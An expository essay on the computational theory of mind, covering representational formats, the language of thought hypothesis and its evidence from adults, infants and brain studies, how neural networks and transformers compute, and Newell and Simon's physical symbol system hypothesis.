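# The computational structure of mental representation as a basis for building artificial minds

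## What is a mental representation, and how can thinking be computation?

A mental representation is an inner state that stands for something and that a thinker uses for that reason. Examples include the belief that whales are mammals and a rat's memory of the way through a maze. Most cognitive scientists explain thinking as computation over such states, meaning that the states change physically according to rules, in ways that make sense given what they represent. This idea also interests engineers, because if thinking is computation, and computation can run on silicon as well as on neurons, then a machine might think, provided someone finds the right states and rules. Since cognitive science began in the 1950s, researchers have disagreed about what form these states take.

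### Vehicle, content and format

Someone could record that a cat is to the left of a dog by writing a sentence, marking a floor plan, or storing a row of numbers in a computer. Philosophers call the physical thing that carries the information the vehicle. The content is what the vehicle represents, here the positions of the two animals. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023) point out in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation* that only some of an object's physical properties matter to its role as a vehicle. In a paper map, the printed shapes and colours matter, but the type of paper does not. In a brain, the firing rates of neurons probably matter, but their colour and smell do not.

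A representation must do more than carry information. The rings in a tree stump match the tree's age, but nothing in the tree uses that information. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) uses this case to explain why many theorists think a representation needs a user as well as a vehicle that carries the information. A representation must also be able to be wrong. A slip of paper describing where a cat is relative to a dog becomes false if the cat walks round to the dog's other side, though the ink has not changed. The simplest theory of content, on which a state represents whatever causes it, fails this requirement. A white wall under a hidden red lamp can cause the same inner state as a red wall. On this theory, the state would mean "red, or white under red light", so nobody could ever mistake one wall for the other. Philosophers still disagree about what should replace the theory.

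Format is the way a vehicle's parts encode its content, and it determines which operations are easy. The neuroscientist David Marr illustrated this with numerals in his book *Vision* (1982). Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Powers of ten are easy to spot in decimal and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. The cat and the dog show the same trade-off.

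The fact that a cat is left of a dog can be written as the sentence LEFT-OF(CAT, DOG), a string of separate, reusable tokens. Adding NOT in front denies the fact, and placing the string after IF makes it a condition. The sentence can also leave the distance between the animals unspecified. But few conclusions follow from it without additional rules. For example, if the dog is left of a mouse, a system needs a rule about "left of" to conclude that the cat is also left of the mouse.

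A map needs no such rule. Once you place the mouse's mark to the right of the dog's, the map also shows where the cat is relative to the mouse. But a map has to put its marks at specific distances from each other, even when the real distances are unknown. Maps also don't support logical operations. The negation of a map is not a map, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* notes, and neither is "this map or that one".

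To represent "the cat is left of the dog" as a row of numbers, we can score each animal's size and tameness from 0 to 1 and put the left animal's scores first. If the cat is (0.2, 0.8) and the dog is (0.5, 0.9), the fact becomes (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.9). The similarity between two facts can then be measured as the distance between their rows. "The kitten is left of the puppy", at (0.1, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9), is 0.22 away by ordinary straight-line distance, while "the dog is left of the cat" is 0.45 away. A system that responds well to the cat and the dog will therefore respond in nearly the same way to the kitten and the puppy, and small errors in the numbers do little harm. Negation is harder to represent, since no obvious change to the four numbers produces "the cat is not left of the dog". Real neural networks use rows of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody chooses what each number stands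 for. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) shows the same sentence first as a grammatical tree and then as about fifty decimals, and a human reader can see nothing in common between the two.

Formats matter for explaining animal minds as well as for designing notations. Female baboons live in troops where families have ranks and each female has a rank within her family, and they seem surprised when experimenters play calls in which a low-ranking female challenges a high-ranking one. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp suggested that they represent the hierarchy in something like a tree diagram. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani point out that moving one animal in a tree changes all her relations at once, whereas a store of sentences would need a separate correction for each of those relations. The experiments show that baboons keep track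 of rank in some format, but the tree is still a guess from their behaviour.

### Thinking as computation

Suppose that a machine has stored two sentences: "If the cat is left of the dog, then the dog is awake" and "The cat is left of the dog". It can reach the conclusion that the dog is awake without any information about animals, by a procedure that deals only in marks:

1. Find a stored string of the form IF … THEN ….
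2. Compare the marks between IF and THEN, one at a time, with each of the other stored strings.
3. If one of them matches, copy out the marks that follow THEN as a new string.

The procedure would run the same way with nonsense words in place of "cat" and "dog", yet it never leads from truths to a falsehood. Logicians count "if A then B" as false only when A is true and B is false, so if the conditional and A are both true, B must be true as well. This rule is called modus ponens. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* draws from it the lesson that mattered most to early cognitive science: a rule about the shapes of sentences can be consistent with their meanings, and because shapes are physical, a chain of ordinary causes can carry the rule out. That gives at least one answer to the old puzzle of how matter could reason.

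Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that a simple imaginary machine can carry out such procedures. It has an endless tape of cells, a scanner that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table. For each internal state of the scanner and each symbol under it, the table fixes what to write or erase, which way to move and which state to enter next. Turing also proved that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape holds a coded copy of the other machine's table, and this universal machine is the model for the programmable computer. Nobody thinks that a brain has an endless tape, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* lists ways in which theorists modify Turing's model, such as finite memory, many operations at once and an element of chance. It also explains that the theory is not meant as a metaphor, because its defenders hold that the mind literally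 computes, though not that anyone could program it.

Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* defines computing in a way that covers sentences and other kinds of representation, using an adding machine as its example. One mapping takes the machine's physical states to numerals, and another takes the numerals to numbers. The machine adds if the states that map to *n* and *m* always cause a state that maps to *n + m*. For example, the states for 2 and 3 cause the state for 5. The same scheme works if the physical states are positions on a map or levels of activity in a network.

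A definition of computation based on mappings may count too many things as computers. With enough ingenuity, one can map the motion of molecules in a wall or a bucket of water onto almost any calculation. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, lists this worry among the main challenges to the theory. One reply is to restrict computation to systems that manipulate representations. Another is to require parts whose function is to carry out a step-by-step procedure, which a bucket of water lacks. A different objection is that if only the shape of a representation has causal effects, its meaning appears to have none. Yet people walk to the grocery store because their intention is about the grocery store. Some philosophers therefore hold that mental computation is sensitive to meaning too.

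### Marr's three levels

Marr held that fully understanding any information-processing device requires explaining it at three levels. He used a supermarket cash register as an example. The computational level concerns what the device does and why. A register adds because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods makes no difference, that paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and that a refund cancels a purchase. Together, those expectations define addition. The algorithmic level covers the representation and the procedure, such as decimal numerals added from the right with carrying. The implementation level covers what physically carries out the procedure, which could be wires and transistors, gears, or a child with a pencil. Two of Marr's contemporaries even used wooden construction toys to build a machine that ran the standard unbeatable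 procedure for tic-tac-toe.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, so theories at different levels can both be true. "The register adds" is compatible with "the register carries digits". But "the register carries digits" conflicts with "the register looks up totals in a table", because they describe the procedure differently. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the mind and argues that logic and grammar describe the problems that minds solve, while neural networks describe how brains approximate the solutions. This reconciles symbolic and neural theories that describe different levels, but it still conflicts with the view that the brain's own procedure manipulates symbols.

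The levels also help us understand machines whose workings are obscure. Language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, begin their training by learning to predict the next piece of text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes how this task alone, without any look inside the network, lets us predict that the models should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even where frequency ought to be irrelevant. When researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% if the answer was 29. Newer models are far stronger, so these figures are dated.

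Some philosophers of science object to treating the levels of analysis as separate layers. They see each level as a simplified description of one integrated mechanism, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on the topic. Even on that view, a description of the procedure and one of the parts that run it can both be correct.

### Two accounts of the procedure

On the symbolic account, thinking is applying rules to structures made of symbols. A symbol is a discrete token that keeps its identity wherever it occurs, so the CAT in LEFT-OF(CAT, DOG) is the same symbol as the CAT in ASLEEP(CAT). Each symbol has its own meaning, and the system contains many explicit rules, often of the form "if these symbols are present, do this". According to the best-known version in philosophy, the language of thought hypothesis, the symbols also combine into something like sentences.

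On the sub-symbolic account, thinking consists of numerical operations on units. Only patterns across many units represent anything, and each unit takes part in many patterns. In *Symbolic versus Subsymbolic Computation and Representation*, Eliasmith and Bechtel (2003) argue that the computational difference is that a symbolic model has a great many rules, while a sub-symbolic model has one or a few equations with adjustable numbers. They also reject the common idea that the contrast is between digital and continuous machines, since sub-symbolic models nearly always run on digital hardware. Speakers presented both approaches on 11 September 1956, at a symposium that the psychologist George Miller later named as the birth of cognitive science.

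### Neural networks and transformers

The sub-symbolic account takes its models from artificial neural networks. A network consists of simple units with weighted links between them. Each unit holds one number, its activation. To find the activation of unit *j*, the computer multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds it by the weight on the link, adds the products and puts the total through a fixed function *f*:

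*a*ⱼ = *f*( Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ )

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight from unit *i* to unit *j*, and *b*ⱼ is a constant. Suppose that *f* turns negative totals into zero and leaves other totals unchanged, and that *b*ⱼ is zero. Two units feed a third through weights of 0.8 and −0.4. Activations of 1 and 0.5 give 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Activations of 0 and 1 give −0.4, which *f* turns into 0. A unit that fires only when both of its inputs are on computes the logical "and", and an engineer can build a digital computer from such units. A network can therefore run a symbolic program, just as a digital computer can simulate a network. So finding neurons in a head, or units in a machine, does not show which account is true of it.

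Units usually come in layers, and the activations of a layer, listed in order, form a vector. A vector of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, where distances and directions can carry meaning. The weights hold what the network has learned and stay fixed while the trained network is in use. What the network represents at a given moment is held in its activations, which change with every input.

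Training sets the weights. They start at random, the network produces an output for some example, and a formula measures the error. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out how much a small change in each weight would alter the error *E*, and each weight moves a little in the direction that reduces it:

*w* ← *w* − *η* ∂*E*/∂*w*

The symbol *η* stands for a small step size. For a language model, the error is large when the network gave a low probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next in the text. Developers repeat the step over trillions of tokens, and then usually train the model further to answer, reason and act. No one writes down any rules of grammar. The finished procedure consists of billions of numbers, so computer scientists have built systems they do not understand, as Ku and colleagues remark.

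Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a design from 2017. It gives each token in a text a vector, which also records the token's position, and revises these vectors layer by layer. The distinctive step is attention, which moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the network computes three more: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query *q*ᵢ at position *i* with the key *k*ⱼ at each position *j* up to that point, by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

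*α*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ/√*d*)

where *d* is the length of a key. Position *i* receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share, and adds the result to its own vector. In "The dog growled because it was hungry", the query at "it" might match the key at "dog" closely enough to give that position a share of 0.9, and the vector at "it" then takes in mostly information about the dog. Each layer contains many such operations side by side, called attention heads, followed by ordinary units of the kind above.

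Attention is relevant to the dispute over symbols because the content at one position determines which other positions the network reads from. Griffiths and colleagues compare this to a conventional computer looking up an address in memory, although an address picks out exactly one location, while attention usually spreads over several.

### Three separate claims

The computational theory of mind claims that minds work by computing over representations. Not every cognitive scientist accepts this. A fielder could catch a ball by calculating where it will land, but Martínez describes a rival explanation in which the fielder runs so that the ball appears to move at a constant speed, and needs no inner model of its path. How much of mental life works like this is an open question, though it is hard to see how the same strategy would extend to planning a holiday for next year.

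The structural claim is that mental representations have a particular form, such as a sentence, a map or a pattern of activity. It neither implies the computational claim nor follows from it. William of Ockham described a mental language in the fourteenth century, long before anyone had a theory of computation, and some recent philosophers accept a language of thought but prefer to model how it works with networks rather than Turing machines.

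The engineering claim is that a machine with the right structure would be a general-purpose thinking machine, able to learn and reason across open-ended tasks. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made this claim for symbols in 1976. Their physical symbol system hypothesis was that any sufficiently large symbol system can be intelligent and that nothing else can. Neither claim follows from facts about people. Even if human thoughts are structured like sentences, a machine with sentence-like states might lack the knowledge, or the means of learning, to do much with them. And a general-purpose thinking machine that worked without symbols would refute the second claim for machines, but it would leave open whether people think in symbols.

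## Why do some cognitive scientists think that thought has the structure of a language?

The most influential case for symbols in the human mind is the language of thought hypothesis, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor revived in *The Language of Thought* (1975). According to the hypothesis, people think in an inner language that philosophers often call Mentalese. It has words, such as one for whales and one for mammals, and a syntax that combines them into sentences like WHALES ARE MAMMALS. The meaning of each sentence depends on its words and their arrangement. Mentalese is not English or any other language that people speak, and it has no sounds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares it to the notation of formal logic and to a computer's machine language.

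On this view, someone who believes that there is orange juice in the fridge has a Mentalese sentence with that meaning, available to guide reasoning and action. Someone who wishes there were juice has the same sentence in a different role. The claim is about the inner states that carry meaning (the "vehicles" of thought) as well as their contents. Everyone agrees that the thought "it is cold and it is wet" concerns two conditions. Fodor added that the inner state itself has two parts, one of which is the same type of state that a person has when believing only that it is cold.

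In 1975, Fodor mainly argued that the best psychological theories of the day already assumed a language of thought. To decide whether to carry an umbrella, for example, a person has to represent what would happen with it and without it, how likely rain is, and how unpleasant it would be to get wet. Infants and animals make choices too, without speaking English, so the inner language can't be English. Fodor made the same kind of argument from theories of perception and speech comprehension. The argument depends on these theories, so a rival theory that explained the same behaviour without inner sentences could weaken it.

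The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that we often credit a system with a belief that it doesn't explicitly store. A programmer once told him that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although no line of the program expressed that belief. Defenders reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that the hypothesis covers only states that occur as steps in a mental process. The chess program does store the positions of the pieces, and its early queen moves are a side effect of its rules. Similarly, most people believe there are no elephants on Jupiter without ever having considered it. The reply works, but it means we can't reliably infer the sentences in someone's head from a list of their beliefs.

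### The argument from productivity

The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued that speakers must know rules for building sentences, because they can understand any number of sentences that they have never heard. Fodor applied the same reasoning to thought:

1. There is no limit to the number of different thoughts a person could have. Anyone who can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter can also think that she gave it to John's daughter's daughter, and so on.
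2. A person has a finite brain and a finite stock of concepts.
3. A finite system can produce an unlimited number of representations only by combining parts, using rules that apply again to their own results.
4. Therefore, people build their thoughts from parts, using rules of this kind.

The obvious objection is that nobody thinks infinitely many thoughts, because life is short and memory is limited. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading builders of neural network models in the 1980s, pointed out that people struggle even with the sentence "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". They concluded that a theory of the mind should explain our limited abilities rather than imaginary unlimited ones.

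Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), answered by distinguishing competence, what a person's knowledge would allow, from performance, which also depends on memory, time and attention. Someone who knows how to add can in principle add numbers of any length, and fails at long ones only because their memory is limited. Pencil and paper help people with both long sums and long sentences, which suggests that they already had the knowledge. Nesting is also not always hard, since most people easily follow a sentence about "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", even when more clauses are added.

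The argument also remains largely persuasive if the number of possible thoughts is finite. Suppose someone has concepts of 1,000 people and things and of 100 relations, such as chasing. These give 1,000 × 100 × 1,000, or 100 million, thoughts such as "*a* chases *b*". Having all of them, at one per second, would take over three years. If any of the 1,000 people and things could be the believer in "*c* believes that *a* chases *b*", there are 100 billion more. Two more layers of belief bring the total to about 10¹⁷, which is more than the number of connections between neurons in a human brain. It is hard to see how anyone could store each of these thoughts separately.

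But this supports only the claim that thoughts have parts and rules for combining them. A baboon might represent the ranks in its troop as a tree diagram, which could also grow without limit because another member or family can always be added.

### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to leave the dispute about productivity undecided, because they had a second argument that does not mention infinity:

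1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. More generally, whoever can think that *a* stands in some relation to *b* can think that *b* stands in that relation to *a*.
2. This regularity is not a coincidence, so it needs an explanation.
3. If both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, then the ability to have one brings with it the ability to have the other. If each thought is an unstructured whole, there is no reason why the two abilities should go together.
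4. Therefore, the two thoughts probably consist of the same parts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared thought without a language-like structure to a language learned from an enormous phrase book. A tourist could memorise the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like that. They thought a mind that could have only 74 unrelated thoughts would be as strange as a native speaker with such a gap.

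To explain systematicity, the same JOHN has to be able to fill either role in a thought about who loves whom, and it has to mean the same thing in both. Some networks of the time instead used one feature for "John as the one who loves" and another for "John as the one who is loved". The thought that John loves the girl then has parts, but a system could contain the first feature without the second. The words in an idiom, by contrast, do not keep their usual meanings, so knowing "kicked" and "bucket" does not help anyone understand that a man who kicked the bucket has died.

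Inference has a similar regularity. Someone who can conclude "it is cold" from "it is cold and it is wet" can also conclude "the shop is open" from "the shop is open and the bus is late". If thoughts have parts, a single operation that extracts the first part of an "and" sentence explains both inferences. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thinking is done by a symbol system, and that a neural network could at most be the hardware it runs on.

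The first premise is well supported for adults, although experiments have found lapses. It is less secure for creatures without language, because the usual evidence comes from what people say and understand. Fodor and Pylyshyn offered the testable conjecture that animals are systematic too. They expected that any animal able to learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

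Even if every animal's thought is systematic, this does not establish that thoughts are like sentences, because maps are also systematic about spatial relations. A map with a mark for a cat and a mark for a dog can show the cat to the left of the dog, and the same two marks can be rearranged to show the dog to the left of the cat. Anyone who wants to show that thought has the structure of a language needs to say what sentences have that maps and pictures lack.

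### Six properties of a mental language

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town*, took on this task. They proposed six properties:

1. Discrete constituents. Someone can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave the rest intact. Nobody can remove the square from a picture of a pink square and leave the pink where it was.
2. Role-filler independence. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same JOHN and the same role of lover, whoever fills it.
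3. Predicate-argument structure. "Mary is tall" applies a predicate to a person, and the result is true or false. A photograph of Mary can be more or less accurate, but it does not single out her height as the thing it asserts.
4. Logical operators. Words such as NOT, AND, OR and IF combine with any sentence, whatever its subject.
5. Inferential promiscuity. Thoughts lead automatically to other thoughts because of their logical form. Someone who notices that there is no coffee left, and who intends to stop at the shop whenever that happens, will plan to stop at the shop.
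6. Abstract content. BOTTLE can represent bottles in general, with no particular shape or colour, whereas a picture of a bottle has to show some shape.

A format could have some of these properties and not others. A set of labels such as {RED, ROUND, HEAVY} has discrete constituents but no roles. A creature could apply OR to two maps and think "either this map is right or that one is", without having predicates. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues therefore do not treat the list as a definition. They hypothesize that the properties tend to occur together in real minds, so finding some of them in a mental system makes it more likely that the others are there too.

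The reasoning is like that of a doctor who suspects a single cause when several symptoms occur together more often than chance would predict. If half of all mental systems had each of the six properties, and the properties were independent, only one system in 64 would have all six. If perception, infant reasoning and automatic adult reasoning all turn out to have most of them, a shared sentence-like format would explain why.

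However, some of the clustering follows from how the properties are defined. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues usually count something as predicate-argument structure only if it has discrete constituents and role-filler independence, and they take logical operators to require role-filler independence as well. Finding abstract content and automatic inference in the same systems as the other properties would be more surprising, and experiments have to show whether they occur there.

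### Evidence from adults

When a bird flies behind a tree and comes out on the other side, we see it as the same bird. Psychologists explain this with object files, temporary records that stay with an object as it moves and collect information about it. In a common experiment, a different item appears briefly inside each of two boxes on a screen. The items vanish, the boxes move, and then an item appears in one of them. People identify it faster if it was in the same box earlier. The same happens when the box first held a picture of an apple and then shows the word "apple", but not when the two items are merely associated, like bread and butter. The file seems to record the object's category, which is a kind of abstract content.

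People can forget whether a book was open or closed while remembering its colour, and they sometimes attach a feature of one object to another. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue from these errors that features are discrete constituents of object files and keep their identity whichever object they belong to. The errors are good evidence against a single picture-like record in which colour and shape are inseparable. But they do not show that object files are structured like sentences, because a visual system that stored colours and shapes separately, and linked each of them to an object, would make the same mistakes.

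Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also see something like the difference between a subject and a predicate. The visual system tracks an object by its location, and often stores its colour without using it for tracking. They compare this to the difference between "that round object is red" and "that red object is round". But the same distinction exists in a labelled folder, where the label picks out a person and the papers inside describe them. Nobody appears to have tested whether object files contain logical operators.

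Other experiments test whether quick, automatic judgments depend on logical form. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues describe a study by Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham in which participants read two conditional sentences about a character called Ibbonif. If a green circle appeared, they could infer that he was trustworthy, and if a purple pentagon appeared, that he was malicious. They then saw one of the shapes. On a test designed to measure attitudes indirectly, participants who had seen the pentagon had a negative attitude to Ibbonif. If automatic attitudes came only from association, the good word and the bad word should have cancelled out. Some participants mistakenly reasoned backwards from the second half of a conditional to the first, and their automatic attitudes reflected the same mistake. So automatic attitudes respond to logical form. But the participants had read English sentences with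 the word "if", so the study does not show that people have logical structures in thought independently of the language they speak.

### Can infants reason by exclusion?

Researchers can avoid this problem by studying infants who have barely begun to speak. In *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants* (2018), Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues tested whether such infants can reason "A or B; not A; therefore B". The researchers showed films to 24 infants aged 12 months and 24 aged 19 months. Two objects with identical tops, such as an umbrella and a doll, went behind a screen. A cup then scooped up one of them, with only its top showing, so the infants could not tell which it was. The screen came down to reveal the umbrella, so the doll had to be in the cup.

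Infants tend to look longer at things they do not expect. The 12-month-olds looked for an average of 6.2 seconds when the cup turned out to contain the doll and 7.6 seconds when it contained an umbrella. The 19-month-olds looked for 7.7 and 10.5 seconds. To test whether the infants were only reacting to seeing an umbrella twice in a row, the researchers made new films in which the expected ending showed the same object twice and the unexpected ending showed two different ones. The 12-month-olds still looked longer at the unexpected ending, for 6.1 seconds compared with 4.2.

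The researchers also looked at the moment when the clue appeared, comparing infants' responses with those to films in which they had already seen which object went into the cup. The infants' pupils widened more when they had to work out which object was in the cup, and they shifted their gaze from the visible object to the cup in 71% of trials, compared with 50% when they already knew. Thirty adults responded similarly. The infants therefore probably drew some inference about the hidden object.

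But the infants may not have used OR or NOT. Jasbi and colleagues (2019) replied that ordinary object tracking would produce the same eye movements. Feiman, Mody and Carey (2022) developed an explanation of this kind in detail in *The development of reasoning by exclusion in infancy*. On their account, the infant remembers that there was an umbrella and a doll, and sees that the cup contains something. When the umbrella turns up elsewhere, the infant has one object without a location and one location with an unidentified object, and matches them. The infant never considers that the umbrella might be in the cup. *Seeing inferences*, a later study of brain activity and eye movements that used similar films, also allows that viewers might represent the cup's contents either as "snake or ball" or as some unspecified *x*. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues had already left open whether the infants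 used language-like structures or a sophisticated system for tracking objects.

To rule out matching, Feiman and colleagues hid a single ball in one of two buckets, showed the child that one bucket was empty, and asked the child to find the ball. Children of 14 months went to the right bucket 44% of the time and children of 17 months 51% of the time, no better than guessing. In an earlier study, 23-month-olds had managed 79%. The younger children did search, but about half the time they chose the empty bucket. The experimenter had handled only that bucket, which might have attracted them to it, so in the next experiment she drew attention to both. Over five experiments, including some in which toddlers had to work out which block made a toy light up, Feiman and colleagues found that children failed at 15 months, showed fragile success at 17 months and succeeded reliably by 20 months.

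In *Do early meanings of negation map onto a fully-fledged negation concept* (2025), Szabó and Kovács found that younger infants could succeed. Thirty 15-month-olds watched an experimenter turn one cup upside down to show that it was empty and lift the other without showing what was inside. The infants chose the correct cup 70% of the time. But when an experimenter told infants of the same age in Hungarian that the toy was not there, they performed at chance with both of the negative expressions tested. Eighteen-month-olds succeeded with both, choosing correctly 66% and 61% of the time. So it seems that children can rule out a location before they understand the words for it. The results for 15-month-olds still conflict with those of Feiman and colleagues, and small differences in procedure may explain why.

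Even clear success with two cups would not require much logic. A child only has to know that a cup cannot both be empty and contain the toy. That knowledge does not require a general NOT that can combine with any thought. The child does not need OR either, because after ruling out one cup, the child may just try the other.

Someone who understands OR should also become more confident in the second option once the first is ruled out. One test uses four cups in two pairs, with a reward in each pair. Once one cup is shown to be empty, its partner certainly has a reward, whereas each cup in the other pair has a 50% chance. Two-and-a-half-year-olds choose at chance between the certain cup and the uncertain ones. An African grey parrot named Griffin chose the certain cup on almost every trial of a modified version. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues suggest that four cups may overload young children's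 memory. Some support for early competence comes from Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024), who found in *A Continuity in Logical Development* that 36 toddlers between 2.3 and 3.2 years old considered and rejected competing options when learning words, learning facts about a person and working out who had won a race. A strategy that works on such different subjects looks more like general logic than a method specific to finding toys. But these toddlers were already learning to talk, so the study doesn't show whether children can reason this way before they have language.

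### Evidence from the brain

Brain imaging can test whether the brain keeps track of who did what to whom. In 2015, Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene scanned people as they read sentences such as "the truck hit the ball" and "the ball hit the truck". These sentences contain the same words, so a brain that recorded only which things were involved would respond to both in the same way. But patterns of activity in part of the left temporal lobe differed between such sentences. The researchers could decode who or what acted from one small region, and who or what was acted on from a neighbouring region.

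This result supports the idea that the brain represents roles separately from the verb, but it does not show that the representations themselves are sentences. The brain might represent "truck" by one pattern in the region for doers and by an unrelated pattern in the region for receivers. It would then be using something like the separate features for "John as the one who loves" and "John as the one who is loved" that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. To support role-filler independence, researchers would need to find that the code for "truck" stays the same in both roles and that later processes use that code. The participants were also reading, so the result may not apply to thought without words.

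Studies of brain injuries help to separate thought from spoken language. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men whose injuries had severely impaired their grammar. The men struggled to work out who did what in sentences where either party could be the doer. But they could still calculate, including subtractions where the order of the numbers matters and sums with brackets inside brackets. At least some structured reasoning can therefore continue without a working grammar of English, which fits the claim that Mentalese is not a spoken language. But the men had learned arithmetic before their injuries, and written sums are also strings of symbols. Their success does not show whether their brains solved the sums with inner sentences or in some other way.

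### Images, maps and magnitudes

Formats other than language explain some findings better. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of objects built from cubes and asked whether the objects were the same or mirror images. The time people took to recognise a match rose almost linearly with the angle between the two views, from about one second when the views were aligned to over four seconds at 180 degrees. People seemed to be rotating an image in their minds. A verbal description of how the cubes connect would be the same at every angle, so it would not explain the delay.

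Pylyshyn, who doubted that mental images have a format of their own, replied that people might be imitating what they know happens when real objects turn. A computer program can also rotate an object by changing a list of coordinates in small steps. The delays are therefore strong evidence that people pass through the angles in between, but weaker evidence that they use a picture to do it.

The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 that rats find their way with a cognitive map, an inner representation of the layout of their surroundings. A map of 20 places needs only 40 numbers, two coordinates for each place, while a list of the distances between them needs 190, one for every pair. A rat could also use the map to work out the distance between two places it has never travelled between. Few researchers accepted Tolman's idea at first, but most now agree that mammals navigate with representations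 of spatial layout. It is not clear that these representations contain predicates or anything like NOT and OR.

Quantities may have their own format, the analog magnitude, which is an inner signal that grows larger and less precise as the quantity increases. In 1983, Warren Meck and Russell Church trained rats to press one lever after two bursts of sound and another after eight. The rats were about equally likely to press either lever after four bursts, rather than after five, the halfway point. Four is twice two and half of eight, so the rats appear to have compared ratios. Analog magnitudes would explain this, but numerals would not, because the symbol 8 is no easier to tell from 16 than from 9. But an imprecise signal is a poor way to represent the difference between exactly 47 and exactly 48.

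No single format does all of this well, which is why many defenders of the language of thought now accept several. An image or a map cannot by itself express the thought that if the tenor is ill, either an understudy will sing or the theatre will cancel the show. Sentences, meanwhile, are awkward for mentally rotating an object. Fodor himself suggested in 1975 that mental images exist alongside Mentalese and interact with it. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept images, maps and magnitudes, and argue only against theories that say every apparent mental sentence is really in some other format. They also suspect that there are several languages of thought, so that a parrot, a 12-month-old child and the adult visual system might each use a different one.

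This position is more plausible than the claim that all thought consists of sentences, but it is also harder to refute, because a defender can attribute any awkward result to another format. The fairest test is to compare explanations one experiment at a time, as Quilty-Dunn and colleagues try to do. Accepting several formats also raises the question, still open, of how they work together. For example, a driver who consults a mental map and concludes "if the bridge is closed, I will be late" has to convert positions on the map into a representation that can follow IF.

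## How far did machines built from explicit symbols get?

To find out whether symbols are enough to build a thinking machine, someone has to build one and see what it can do, because experiments on people cannot settle the question. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon began writing some of the first symbol-manipulating programs in the mid-1950s. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they generalized from twenty years of such programs to the physical symbol system hypothesis: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient ..."

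### What the hypothesis claims

Newell and Simon defined a symbol as a physical pattern that can be part of a larger structure called an expression. For example, LEFT-OF(CAT, DOG) is an expression made of three symbols. A physical symbol system contains expressions and the processes that create, change, copy and destroy them.

An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. An account number in a bank's computer designates an account because the program can use the number to look up or change the balance. An expression can also designate a process, and the system can interpret the expression if it can carry out that process. Computers do this whenever they run a stored program. Newell and Simon added that a symbol can designate anything and that the system can hold an essentially unlimited number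 of expressions. Ordinary computers nearly meet this definition.

Newell and Simon used "sufficient" to mean that any large enough system of this kind could be organised to act as intelligently as people do, across as wide a range of situations. They used "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be such a system.

By 1976, symbolic programs could play chess, schedule work and interpret simple scenes. Newell and Simon took these programs as evidence that symbol systems were sufficient for intelligence, but admitted that few performed at an expert level. The best-known exceptions they cited were a checkers program and DENDRAL, which worked out molecular structures.

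To argue that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence, Newell and Simon relied on psychology. They asked people to think aloud while solving problems, and wrote programs that went through similar steps. This method favours thinking that people can put into words, and reveals little about how they recognise a face. Newell and Simon also pointed out that no rival theory had shown how to produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. That was a fair point in 1976, but it would no longer hold once a rival theory did so.

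### Solving problems by reducing differences

Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver (GPS), from about 1957, used means-ends analysis. The program compared its current situation with its goal, found a difference, applied an operation that reduces differences of that kind, and then compared again.

To solve the equation 5*x* + 3 = 2*x* + 15, the program has to reach an expression of the form *x* = a number. One difference from that form is the 2*x* on the right, so the program subtracts 2*x* from both sides to get 3*x* + 3 = 15. It then subtracts 3 from both sides to get 3*x* = 12, and divides by 3 to get *x* = 4. It chooses each step based on the remaining differences from the goal, unlike a program that could solve the equation by trying numbers at random.

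Sometimes the right operation is not yet possible, and making it possible becomes a new goal. In Newell and Simon's example, a parent wants to take a child to nursery school. Driving would reduce the distance, but the car will not start, so the parent needs a battery, a repair shop to install it, and a telephone to call the shop.

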